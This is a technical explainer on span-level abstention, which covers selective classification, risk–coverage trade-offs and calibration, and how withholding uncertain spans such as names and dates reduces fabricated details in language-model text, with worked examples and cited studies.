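# Span-Level Abstention: Withholding Uncertain Names and Details to Reduce Fabrication in Generated Text

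## Selective classification: when a classifier declines to answer

Span-level abstention is a way to reduce false statements in text written by a language model. The system estimates how likely each short stretch of text (a name, a date, a citation) is to be right, removes or weakens the doubtful ones, and keeps the rest. In a biography, it might keep the subject's profession and country but remove the year of birth. The idea comes from selective classification, the part of machine learning that studies classifiers that can decline to answer. The field dates back at least to Chow (1957), who worked out how a machine that reads printed characters should decide which ambiguous ones to reject. The same reasoning applies to a doubtful date in generated text.

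### Why fluent text can be false

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The system picks one, usually a likely one, appends it and repeats the step. No part of this loop checks whether a statement is true. Training moves the probabilities towards the patterns of a very large body of existing text, and the model learns form more easily this way than isolated facts. After the words "her birthday is", a date is almost certain to follow, but it may be the wrong date. Fabricated content is fluent text that is false, or that has no support in the world or in a given source. Most papers call it hallucination.

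For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 600 billion parameters, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that a model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so for each person 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that a model trained only on that text will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

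The bound holds for models whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the text, which this stage of training tends to produce. It does not depend on token-by-token generation, so a different architecture would not remove it. But a system that declines to answer, by outputting "I don't know" wherever it lacks the fact, makes no such errors, so Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that fabrication is inevitable.

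### Risk and coverage

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out the definitions that most later work uses. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The predictor f maps an input x to an answer, and the selection function g determines whether the system gives that answer (g(x) = 1) or abstains (g(x) = 0). In practice, g nearly always equals 1 when a confidence score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

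Selective classification and span-level abstention both address abstention due to low confidence. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, also covers abstaining from questions that nobody could answer and requests that conflict with human values.

Two numbers describe how a selective classifier performs. Coverage is the share of items that it accepts. Risk is the share of errors among the accepted items. In symbols, with Y for the true answer, ℓ for a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E for the average over all inputs:

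coverage = E[g(X)]

risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

The risk is the fraction of answered questions that the classifier gets wrong, so the denominator excludes questions it declines to answer.

Suppose a classifier answers ten questions, six of them correctly, with these confidence scores:

| Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | right |
| 0.95 | right |
| 0.91 | right |
| 0.86 | wrong |
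| 0.80 | right |
| 0.74 | right |
| 0.65 | wrong |
| 0.58 | right |
| 0.45 | wrong |
| 0.30 | wrong |

Raising the threshold gives the following:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Risk need not fall steadily as coverage shrinks. Here the risk is zero for the three most confident answers, rises to 25% when the fourth answer, which is confident but wrong, is included, and then falls to 20% and 17% as two correct answers are added.

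The area under this curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. For the ten answers, AURC is the average of the risks at coverages of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, which comes to 0.19. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) interpret AURC as the expected risk when the required coverage is picked at random, with every level equally likely. This equal weighting is a reason for caution, since few applications use the whole range of coverages. A system that must answer nine questions in ten does not benefit from low risk at 20% coverage, even though that lowers its AURC.

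Risk can fall steeply as coverage is reduced. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the method to deep networks, with a statistical guarantee for each threshold, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network misclassified about 6.5% of the images when it had to label all of them. The risk was 2.6% at 90% coverage and 0.9% at 79% coverage. The images withheld at 79% coverage included nearly nine-tenths of all the errors, but the network had labelled about three in four of them correctly. When errors are rare to begin with, a system using even a good score withholds more right answers than wrong ones.

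A classifier can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting every input, so El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a learner could guarantee zero risk and still answer some inputs. They assumed noise-free data, where some classifier among the candidates is perfect. If the set of candidates is finite, the learner can do this by answering only when all the candidates that fit the training examples agree on the input. With infinitely many candidates, this is impossible in general. Even for classifiers that separate two classes by a straight line or plane, some distributions of inputs force a zero-risk learner to reject everything.

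### When abstaining pays

Where to put the threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with silence. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost w points, and an abstention score 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p)w

and this is greater than zero exactly when p > w/(1 + w). With w = 1 the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With w = 9 it should answer only above 0.9. With w = 0, where errors cost nothing, it should always guess.

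In the ten-question example, the 0.90 threshold scores best when the penalty is 9. Its three right answers score 3 points, while the 0.70 threshold scores 5 − 9 = −4 and answering everything scores 6 − 36 = −30. When the penalty is 1, the 0.70 threshold scores best with 4 points, compared with 3 for the 0.90 threshold and 2 for answering everything.

Kalai and colleagues use the same relation in the other direction. They propose stating a confidence target t in test questions for language models and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so a target of 0.9 carries a penalty of 9. (For t = 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Such scoring amounts to w = 0, so developers who tune a model to do well on these benchmarks are tuning it to guess.

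The threshold w/(1 + w) is Chow's reject rule on a different scale. In the version from Chow's 1970 paper, as Franc and colleagues present it, a wrong answer incurs a loss, a rejection incurs a fixed loss ε, and the best policy is to give the answer with the lowest expected loss unless that loss exceeds ε. Relative to a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + w, so with a penalty of w = 9, one error is as bad as ten abstentions. Dividing both losses by 1 + w sets the loss for an error at 1 and the loss for a rejection at ε = 1/(1 + w). Chow's rule then rejects when 1 − p > ε, which is the same as p < w/(1 + w).

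Often nobody can say how much worse an error is than a rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where a needless handover would have to be weighed against a crash. One can instead fix the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise risk. Chow had already treated a form of the latter in 1957, minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. Franc and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are known, these two formulations and the one that weighs errors against rejections lead to the same kind of policy and differ only in the threshold. The classifier accepts when the expected loss of its answer is below the threshold, rejects when it is above, and if necessary tosses a weighted coin when the two are equal.

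The threshold is easy to misplace when it is set from a target risk, because the target applies to the average over all accepted answers. A target of 5% can therefore allow an answer with a much higher chance of error if safer answers offset it. Nine answers with a 2% chance of error and one with a 30% chance have an average risk of 4.8%, so all ten may pass, but someone who reads only the tenth still faces a 30% chance of error. If each answer has to be dependable, a cost threshold is the better tool.

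### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can rank answers well, be well calibrated, or both. It ranks well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A common measure of ranking is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten questions give 24 such pairs, and 20 are in the correct order, so the AUC is 0.83. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give the usual definition of calibration in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*: for every t, a fraction t of the answers with score t are right. For example, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be right.

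The risk–coverage curve depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Halving all ten scores in the example makes them badly calibrated, with a top score of 0.49, but a threshold of 0.35 now accepts the same six answers that 0.70 accepted before, so the curve, the AURC and the AUC don't change. Conversely, a score of 0.6 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, since six of the ten are right, but useless for selection because it doesn't rank the answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore require only that a score provide "ranking rather than absolute probability values".

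Their experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, shows how much the ranking matters. They compared two scores on the same task. The simpler score was the network's highest output probability. The other measured how much the output varied over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. At 60% coverage, the risk was 10% with the simpler score and more than 20% with the other.

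Calibration is necessary when the threshold is derived from a cost. With the halved scores, a system that answers only above 0.9 would never answer. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, stress that Chow's rule is optimal only if the class probabilities are exactly known, and they show that errors in the estimates can do more than misplace the threshold. If the estimates are too high for one class and too low for another, a single threshold accepts too much of the first and too little of the second, and no setting fixes both because the ranking across classes is wrong.

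Their remedy is a separate threshold for each class. On aerial and radar images of farmland with five types of ground cover, this gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at the rejection rates they compared, which went up to 20%. But they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used for the comparison, so the reported gain is probably too large.

Recalibration mostly does not improve the curve. Rabanser and Papernot note that any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the set of accepted answers at a given coverage unchanged. Temperature scaling, the most popular correction, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With several classes, this can change the order slightly. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10, it brought the scores much closer to calibration but left the shortfall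 from a perfect ranking almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that shortfall the most, because averaging does reorder the answers. Some corrections make selection worse. For example, sorting scores into a few bins and giving each bin a single value creates ties, and selection among tied answers is random.

Even with a perfect ranking, a predictor that makes any errors has an AURC above zero. If it is right on a share a of all items, it can reach zero risk only up to coverage a. Beyond that, it has to accept errors, and its accuracy at coverage c is at best a/c. For the ten questions, a perfect order would give an AURC of 0.11. The actual AURC is 0.19, so better selection could remove at most about 0.08, which researchers call the excess AURC.

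When two systems use different predictors, the one with the lower AURC may give better answers without being better at selecting which to withhold. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters purely to answer factual questions more accurately. AURC improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score, even though AUC fell in many of those 28.

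### Why an error rate needs its coverage

Withholding answers at random also reduces the number of errors, but it doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable. Withholding five of the ten answers at random lowers the expected number of wrong ones from four to two, or from 40% to 20% of the questions asked. The expected number of right answers also falls, from six to three, so the risk among the remaining answers is still 40%. Selection by confidence at the same coverage keeps four right answers and one wrong one.

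A formula that follows from the analysis by Zhang and colleagues makes the difference exact. Take a predictor whose error rate without abstention is r₀, let the system keep a share c of its answers, and let q be the share of wrong answers among those it withholds. Then

risk = (r₀ − (1 − c) · q) / c

Withholding answers at random gives q = r₀, so the risk stays at r₀. Risk falls only if the withheld answers are wrong more often than the average answer. In the example, three of the four answers withheld at the 0.70 threshold are wrong, so q = 0.75, compared with r₀ = 0.40. The risk is then (0.40 − 0.30)/0.60, or 17%, as in the table.

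A single score that ignores coverage can favour almost any system. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. The first gives far fewer wrong answers per question asked (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives far more right ones (72% against 4.95%). Counting only wrong answers treats an abstention as equal to a right answer, while counting only right answers treats it as equal to a wrong one. Accuracy on the answered questions alone doesn't score abstentions, but it leaves out how many there were. None of these figures shows which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

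A fair comparison of selective classifiers compares their risk at equal coverage, and the same standard applies to text. A filter that halves the number of fabricated names in a set of biographies may be excellent or worthless, depending on how many correct names it also removes, since deleting every second name would roughly halve the number too.

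## From whole answers to spans of text

The most direct way to apply selective classification to text is to treat a whole answer as a single item. A language model writes the answer, a scoring function assigns it one confidence score, and the system either shows the answer or outputs something like "I don't know". Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, call this selective generation, by analogy with selective prediction.

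### Accepting or rejecting a whole answer

Ren, Luo and their co-authors were worried about unfamiliar inputs. They trained a summariser on BBC news, and for some CNN articles it produced the summary "All images are copyrighted". Nothing in that summary is worth keeping, so it is right to reject all of it. The probability the model assigned to its output was a poor guide to such cases, since on average it was higher for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC articles, the kind it was trained on.

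Question answering gave a similar result. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model wrote four answers to each question, and the system chose one and scored it. The paper measured how accuracy changed as the system withheld the lowest-scoring answers. Scoring each answer by its overall probability gave an AUC of 0.40, worse than guessing. Asking the model whether its answer was correct, and using the probability of "Yes" as the score, raised the AUC to 0.74. On summaries of Reddit posts, however, the same method gave an AUC of only 0.52. Part of that drop may come from the labels, since an automatic judge that agreed with human raters 71% of the time decided which summaries were good. Whether a summary is good is also a vaguer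 question than whether an answer is true.

Selective generation suits short answers because they usually state one fact. If someone asks when Amelia Earhart was born and the model is unsure of the year, rejecting the answer discards no other information.

Measuring the risk still requires a rule for what counts as correct. A classifier's label can be compared directly with the true label, but generated text can word the same fact in many ways. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, meaning that the reference must be true whenever the generated answer is. For example, when asked who plays Draco Malfoy, the open model Alpaca-7B named Tom Felton, while the reference answer was "Thomas Andrew Felton". Exact matching counts this as an error, so a selector trained on exact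 matches rejected the answer, while the entailment-based selector accepted it.

Lee and colleagues tested their selector, which has a statistical guarantee on the error rate, on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it answered 73% of the questions and got 16% of those wrong. With the weaker Alpaca-7B, it answered 32% and got 7% of those wrong.

One of their examples shows that a single verdict on a whole answer can miss a fabricated detail. Asked when the film about Benjamin Button came out, Alpaca-7B answered that "The Curious Journey of Benjamin Button" was released in 2008, and the researchers count this as correct. The year is correct, though it does not strictly entail the reference date of 25 December 2008. The title, however, is fabricated, since the film is called *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*.

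### Why long texts need a smaller unit

Longer texts contain many more such mixtures. Consider this sentence, adapted from an example that Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, use to make the same point:

> Amelia Earhart was an American aviator who was born in Kansas in 1899 and flew solo across the Atlantic in 1932.

The sentence gives six details about Earhart: her nationality, profession, state of birth, year of birth, solo flight and the year of that flight. Only the year of birth is wrong, since she was born in 1897. A system that can only accept or reject the whole sentence has to either show the wrong year or discard the five correct details with it.

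The problem grows quickly with length. Suppose a biography makes 30 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and suppose the errors are independent, so that one wrong claim makes no other claim more or less likely to be wrong. The chance that the whole text is free of error is then

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

Even a perfect filter that passed only error-free texts would reject 79% of these biographies. The rejected biographies would average 28.1 correct claims and 1.9 wrong ones, so the filter would discard about 15 correct claims for every wrong one. It would discard 77% of all correct claims. For 90% of the biographies to be error-free, each claim would need a 99.65% chance of being correct.

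Treating errors as independent is a simplification. A model tends to know a lot about some people and little about others, so its errors cluster in fewer texts, leaving more texts free of error. If claims were 99% reliable for half the subjects and 91% reliable for the other half, the average would still be 95%, but about 40% of the texts would be free of error instead of 21%. In the extreme case, where all the claims in a text are right or wrong together, rejecting whole texts would discard no correct claims.

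But 95% is also generous. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies of 500 people without looking anything up. The share of correct claims ranged from 65% (GPT-4o mini) to 79% (GPT-4o), and responses in the study contained about 25 claims each. If each of 25 independent claims had a 79% chance of being correct, about three texts in a thousand would contain no errors.

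A system could reject fewer texts by allowing a few errors in each, but it would then release false statements without marking them.

### Rejecting summaries or flagging sentences

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, compared the two approaches directly on medical summaries of five kinds of source, from doctor-patient conversations to biomedical articles. The open model Llama-3.3-70B wrote the summaries, and GPT-5 labelled each sentence as supported by the source or not. Between 4% and 9% were unsupported. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then rated each sentence five times on how well the source supported it, and the average served as the confidence score.

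CARE flags every sentence whose score is at or below a threshold and leaves the draft intact for a clinician to check. The researchers compared it with two methods that reject whole summaries, one using the lowest sentence score in the summary and the other using the mean score. All three methods aimed to let at most 15% of summaries reach the reader with an unsupported sentence that the system had neither flagged nor withheld. The researchers set every threshold with the same calibration rule and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

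| Source | Summaries rejected (lowest score) | Summaries rejected (mean score) | Sentences flagged by CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 83.6% | 59.3% | 13.7% |
| Hospital records | 78.8% | 56.8% | 13.5% |
| Radiology findings | 68.1% | 28.7% | 24.4% |
| Discharge notes | 81.2% | 78.5% | 22.6% |
| Biomedical articles | 28.5% | 27.5% | 7.7% |

Rejecting whole summaries thus withheld 28–84% of them, while CARE flagged 8–24% of sentences. Many of the rejected summaries contained no fabrication. Depending on the source, the lowest-score rule rejected 6–73% of all fabrication-free summaries, and the mean-score rule rejected 10–44%.

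The mean-score rule is the fairer comparison because the lowest-score rule was stricter than the target required, letting errors through in only 3–12% of summaries. The mean-score rule came close to the 15% target on every source and still rejected more than half of the summaries on three of them.

An example from the same study shows where the saving comes from. One consultation summary had 33 sentences, two of them unsupported. CARE flagged six sentences, including both unsupported ones. Another flagged sentence had a support score of zero even though the source supported it, so a rule that judged the summary by its lowest sentence score would have rejected the whole summary at any threshold.

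Four of those six flags were false alarms, which is fairly typical. The reported rates imply that roughly half to three-quarters of all flags fell on supported sentences. That is tolerable when a clinician reads each flagged sentence and keeps the correct ones, but a system that automatically deleted every flagged sentence would lose more correct sentences than false ones.

The small share of sentences that CARE flags also depends on the summariser. When Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini on two of the sources, CARE had to flag 37–62% of sentences to meet the same target. Because the labels and the scores both came from GPT-5 models, shared mistakes could make the method look more efficient than it is. But in a small check on 46 documents, CARE flagged 73 of the 83 sentences that clinicians had marked as fabricated.

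### Choosing the unit

A sentence is still a coarse unit. In the Earhart example, a sentence-level system would flag all six details because of one year. The choice among smaller units depends on whether the unit can be true or false, whether the system can find it in the text, and whether the system can judge it while the model is still writing.

| Unit | In the example | Can it be true or false? | Can the system locate it? | Can it judge the unit during writing? |
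|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | The biography containing the sentence | Only as a whole; one error makes it false | Yes, but not the error inside it | No, only at the end |
| Sentence | The full sentence | Only as a whole; one detail in six makes it false | Yes, but not the error inside it | At the full stop |
| Atomic claim | "Amelia Earhart was born in 1899" | Yes | Not directly, because the claim is a rewording | Usually only after the text is finished |
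| Span | "1899" | Yes, given the words around it | Yes | As soon as the span is complete |
| Token | "18", then "99" | Often not | Yes | Immediately |

Bouchard and colleagues compared sentences with atomic claims from the same biographies. They found that 65–79% of claims were correct, but only 35–53% of sentences were. Some of this gap may exist because they left subjective claims out of the first figure but kept all sentences in the second. Errors were also harder to detect at sentence level. For each model, the best sentence-level score had an AUC of 0.65–0.72, compared with 0.73–0.80 for the best claim-level score. This is probably because a sentence gets a single score even when only one of its details is wrong.

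Dropping individual claims can remove a lot of fabrication. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the less confident half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. That works out to removing about four-fifths of the wrong claims, but also more than a third of the right ones.

Smaller units are not better for every scoring method. One method turns each unit into a question, has the model answer it several times and checks whether the answers agree. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" leads to the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" But "comedian" and "writer" are also correct answers, so the answers can disagree even when the claim is true. The full sentence listing all her professions gives a better question. On the biographies, this method did worse with claims than with sentences for all five models.

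The main drawback of atomic claims is that they are not part of the text. For example, the claim "Amelia Earhart was born in 1899" appears nowhere in the example sentence. After rejecting the claim, a system must work out which words expressed it, or have a model rewrite the text from the remaining claims, as Goren and colleagues do. Rewriting produces fluent text, but it can introduce new errors.

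Tokens, by contrast, are easy to locate, but in a wrong year such as "1899", the token "18" is not false until "99" follows it. Token labels therefore normally come from longer stretches of text that an annotator has marked as false.

A span has an exact location in the text and can be true or false, but its truth depends on context. "1932" is right as the year of Earhart's solo Atlantic flight and would be wrong as the year of her birth. Someone also has to decide where each span begins and ends. If the system treats "born in Kansas in 1899" as one span, withholding the wrong year also removes Kansas, which is correct. Some errors involve more than a single word. In "Earhart crossed the Atlantic alone before she learned to fly", both events are real and only their order is wrong, so the smallest false span is a whole clause. Names and dates are easier to handle because their boundaries are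 usually clear.

### Span-level risk and coverage

With spans as the unit, risk and coverage keep the meaning they have for classifiers, but the items now come in groups, one group per text. Let text i contain nᵢ spans. For span j of that text, let gᵢⱼ be 1 if the system keeps the span and 0 if it withholds it, and let eᵢⱼ be 1 if the span is false and 0 if it is true. The number of spans kept in text i, and the number of false spans among them, are

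kᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ

wᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ · eᵢⱼ

One way to combine N texts is to pool all their spans:

pooled coverage = Σᵢ kᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢ

pooled risk = Σᵢ wᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ

Another is to compute both figures for each text and then take the average:

per-text coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ kᵢ/nᵢ

per-text risk = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ/kᵢ

These can differ a lot when texts differ in length. Suppose one text is the Earhart sentence and the other is a longer biography with 24 spans. In the Earhart sentence, the system withholds "Kansas" and "1932", which are right, and keeps "1899", which is wrong. In the biography, it keeps 20 spans, one of them false.

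| | Spans | Kept | False among kept | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earhart sentence | 6 | 4 | 1 | 66.7% | 25% |
| Longer biography | 24 | 20 | 1 | 83.3% | 5% |
| Both, pooled | 30 | 24 | 2 | 80% | 8.3% |
| Both, averaged per text | | | | 75% | 15% |

The per-text risk is almost twice the pooled risk, although the system withheld the same spans. Pooling gives the chance that a randomly chosen surviving span is false, so long texts dominate the result. Averaging the risks of individual texts gives each text equal weight, which is closer to what a reader of one randomly chosen text would encounter. However, if the system withholds every span of a text, the risk for that text is 0/0. Counting it as zero rewards the system for withholding everything, and leaving the text out means that different thresholds are compared on different sets of texts.

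Both versions of coverage count every span equally, but a reader loses less information when "American" is removed than when an exact date of birth is. Goren and colleagues therefore define coverage as the share of information kept. They estimate the information in each claim by how far it narrows down the set of people or things it could describe, then divide the total information after editing by the total before.

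Many texts can contain an error even when the span-level risk is low. If a biography keeps 28 spans and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is about 25%, again assuming independence. CARE's 15% target applies to whole summaries with a missed error, so it is much stricter than a span-level target of 15% would be.

### Withholding a span or stopping the text

A system that judges text during writing can also stop at the first doubtful point. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) formalises this rule. Its monitor is a small neural network that takes as input the language model's attention maps, which describe how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Before the system shows the next token, a selection function g checks the text so far. If g = 1, the token appears and writing continues. If g = 0, the system withholds the token and halts, and the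 reader gets only the text before it.

In the Earhart example, a monitor that correctly flags the year would leave the reader with "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator who was born in Kansas in", which contains three of the six details. Withholding only "1899" would keep five. Neither version contains a false statement, so they have the same risk and differ only in coverage.

Halting makes each decision depend on all the earlier ones. A span reaches the reader only if the system accepted every span before it as well as the span itself. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of spans, independently of one another, in a text of 30. Withholding the flagged spans keeps 95% of the text on average. With halting, span t survives with probability 0.95ᵗ, so the expected coverage is

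(1/30) · (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95³⁰) ≈ 0.50

A false alarm is also far more expensive near the beginning of a text than near the end.

To measure coverage under this rule, Bar-Shalom and colleagues use two numbers. Token-coverage is the fraction of each response that the reader receives, averaged over responses. Full-response coverage is the share of responses that the system never interrupts. For risk they use a compromise between pooling and averaging. They divide the number of false units shown in each response by the full length of that response, add these fractions up, and divide by the sum of the fractions shown. In the notation above, this is

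risk = Σᵢ (wᵢ/nᵢ) / Σᵢ (kᵢ/nᵢ)

It gives 13.9% for the two texts in the table. Every text has equal weight before any withholding, and a text with nothing left adds zero to both sums.

They tested the monitor on six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each time training it on five and applying it to the sixth. The tasks were summarising news, answering questions from supplied passages and describing businesses from structured records. When Llama-2-13B answered questions, halting at 90% token coverage cut the rate of fabrication by more than 43% and left 73% of responses complete. The interrupted responses must therefore have lost a little over a third of their length on average.

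Of the 18 combinations of model and task, that was the one where the monitor best separated false from correct text. Across all 18, the monitor's better version had an average AURC of 8.9 (with risk as a percentage), compared with 12.3 when the confidence score was the probability of each token. The two were equal, at 19.8, when Qwen2.5-3B described businesses.

Halting does save the computation needed to generate the rest of the text, and it prevents an error from spreading. If the model has written that Earhart was born in 1899 and later gives her age at the time of the flight, the age will probably be wrong too. Blanking out "1899" in the finished text would leave the wrong age in place unless the system flagged it separately. In a text whose details are mostly independent, such as a short biography, halting loses many correct statements in exchange for this protection. It makes more sense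 for a calculation or a chain of reasoning, where one false step can invalidate everything after it.

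## Named entities as the unit of abstention

Named entities are the easiest spans to withhold because their boundaries are usually clear and a system can check each one as soon as it is complete. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, chose entities for these reasons and because a false claim typically contains a fabricated or misused entity. Withholding names alone can prevent only the false claims that contain such an entity.

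### Names that are missing from the source

Research on automatic summarisation began checking named entities early, because a summary comes with a source document to check it against. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level factual consistency of abstractive text summarization*, described "entity hallucination", in which a summary names something that the source does not mention, and reduced it by filtering the training data. A program can detect such names with little computation by listing the names in the summary and looking for each one in the source. However, this check also flags names that are correct but absent from the source.

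Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, measured how often this happens. They generated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles with BART, a language model trained for the task, and three annotators judged 290 entities in 50 of the summaries. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Entity in the summary | Number | Used correctly |
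|---|---|---|
| In the article, in exactly the same form | 145 | 90% |
| In the article, in another form | 86 | 90% |
| Not in the article, but a reader can infer it | 17 | 88% |
| Not in the article, and a reader cannot infer it | 42 | counted as fabricated |

Of the 59 entities absent from the articles, 71% were fabricated. The other 29% followed from something the article mentioned, as "USA" follows from "New York". A system that withheld every absent entity would have been wrong to withhold these, except for about two that the summary had put in the wrong place. A check that looked only for exact matches would have flagged 145 entities, of which only 42 were fabricated, because the articles contained most of the others in a different spelling or date format.

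The annotators also counted a name as fabricated if the article didn't support it, even if it might be true. This standard is sensible for a summary because readers expect to learn what the article reported.

Checking whether a name appears in the source cannot catch a name used in the wrong place, as when a summary swaps the judge and the defendant. Akani and colleagues found that about 10% of the entities present in the articles were misused, or roughly 23 in their sample. That sample deliberately over-represented entities absent from the source, which made up only about 5% of entities in the wider set of summaries. If the 10% misuse rate holds there too, 100 entities would include three or four fabricated names and nine or ten misused ones.

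The researchers used the check to choose between summaries, not to withhold names. For each article, they generated many candidates and picked one with the lowest share of absent entities. On XSum, a collection of very short news summaries, this cut the share of summaries with at least one absent entity from 52% to 21%. On ten of those summaries, annotators judged 62% of the entities correct, compared with 49% for summaries generated the usual way.

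A useful definition of entity-level fabrication has to include both names that refer to nothing real and names that refer to something real but make the statement around them false. When the text has a source, the test is whether the source supports the name in that position.

### How much of the fabrication is in names

Text written without a source takes more work to check, because it has to be compared with outside evidence. In *HalluEntity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) started with a set of biographies written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which other researchers had already split into atomic claims and checked against Wikipedia. They used GPT-4o to match each verdict to the words that expressed the claim, then corrected the results by hand. The resulting dataset contains 157 biographies divided into 18,785 labelled units, 15% of which were fabricated.

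Yeh and colleagues call every unit an "entity", but most are not named entities. The units cover the whole text and include "is", "was born" and "his roles in soap operas". The labelling instructions, printed in an earlier version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, set neutral words and words shared by several claims to true by default. If a biography gives the wrong birthplace, the place is labelled false but "was born" is still labelled true. The 15% understates how often the informative parts of a biography are wrong, because many units are words like "on" that could hardly be false.

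The researchers also reported rates for individual words. They found the named entities with spaCy, a standard language-processing program that counts dates and quantities as entities too.

| Words | Share of all words | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| **By word class** | | |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% |
| Common nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 15.1% | 11.7% |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% |
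| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% |
| **By named entity** | | |
| Outside named entities | 73.8% | 18.2% |
| Inside named entities | 26.2% | about 30% |
| **By position in the sentence** | | |
| First six words | | 9% |
| Middle | | 25% |
| Last six words | | 36% |

Among the types of named entity, names of people had the lowest rate, 13.4%, probably because the prompt supplied the name of each biography's subject. The rate rises across the sentence for a similar reason, since English sentences tend to open with a subject the reader already knows and end with new details such as a place or a date. The labelling rules add to this rise by marking words like "he was born" as true.

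Named entities are thus a good place to look for errors, but they make up only about a quarter of the text. As shares of all words, the fabricated words come to

inside named entities: 0.262 × 0.30 ≈ 0.079

outside named entities: 0.738 × 0.182 ≈ 0.134

so named entities contain 0.079/(0.079 + 0.134) ≈ 37% of the fabricated words, or roughly four in ten. This limits even a perfect system. If it withheld every fabricated name and no correct one, about six in ten fabricated words would stay in the text. The share of fabricated words would fall from 21% to 15%, while coverage, counted in words, would be 92%.

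As a rough check, the rates by word class give a result close to the first estimate. Names and dates consist mainly of proper nouns and numbers, which make up 23% of the words and, assuming the same total, 34% of the fabricated ones. The total of 0.213 is also plausible. The five classes in the table account for 0.169 of it, which leaves a rate of about 12% for the remaining words, such as verbs, pronouns and articles, similar to the rate for prepositions.

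The 30% fabrication rate inside named entities is the least certain input. Yeh and colleagues state only that this rate is nearly double the rate outside and often exceeds 30%, and the low rate for people's names pulls the average down. At 25%, named entities would contain 33% of the fabricated words, and at 36% they would contain 41%. Yeh and colleagues also write that named entities make up one-third of the words, but their figure for the other words leaves 26%. Using one-third would give a result of 45%. In each of these cases, more than half of the fabricated words are outside named entities.

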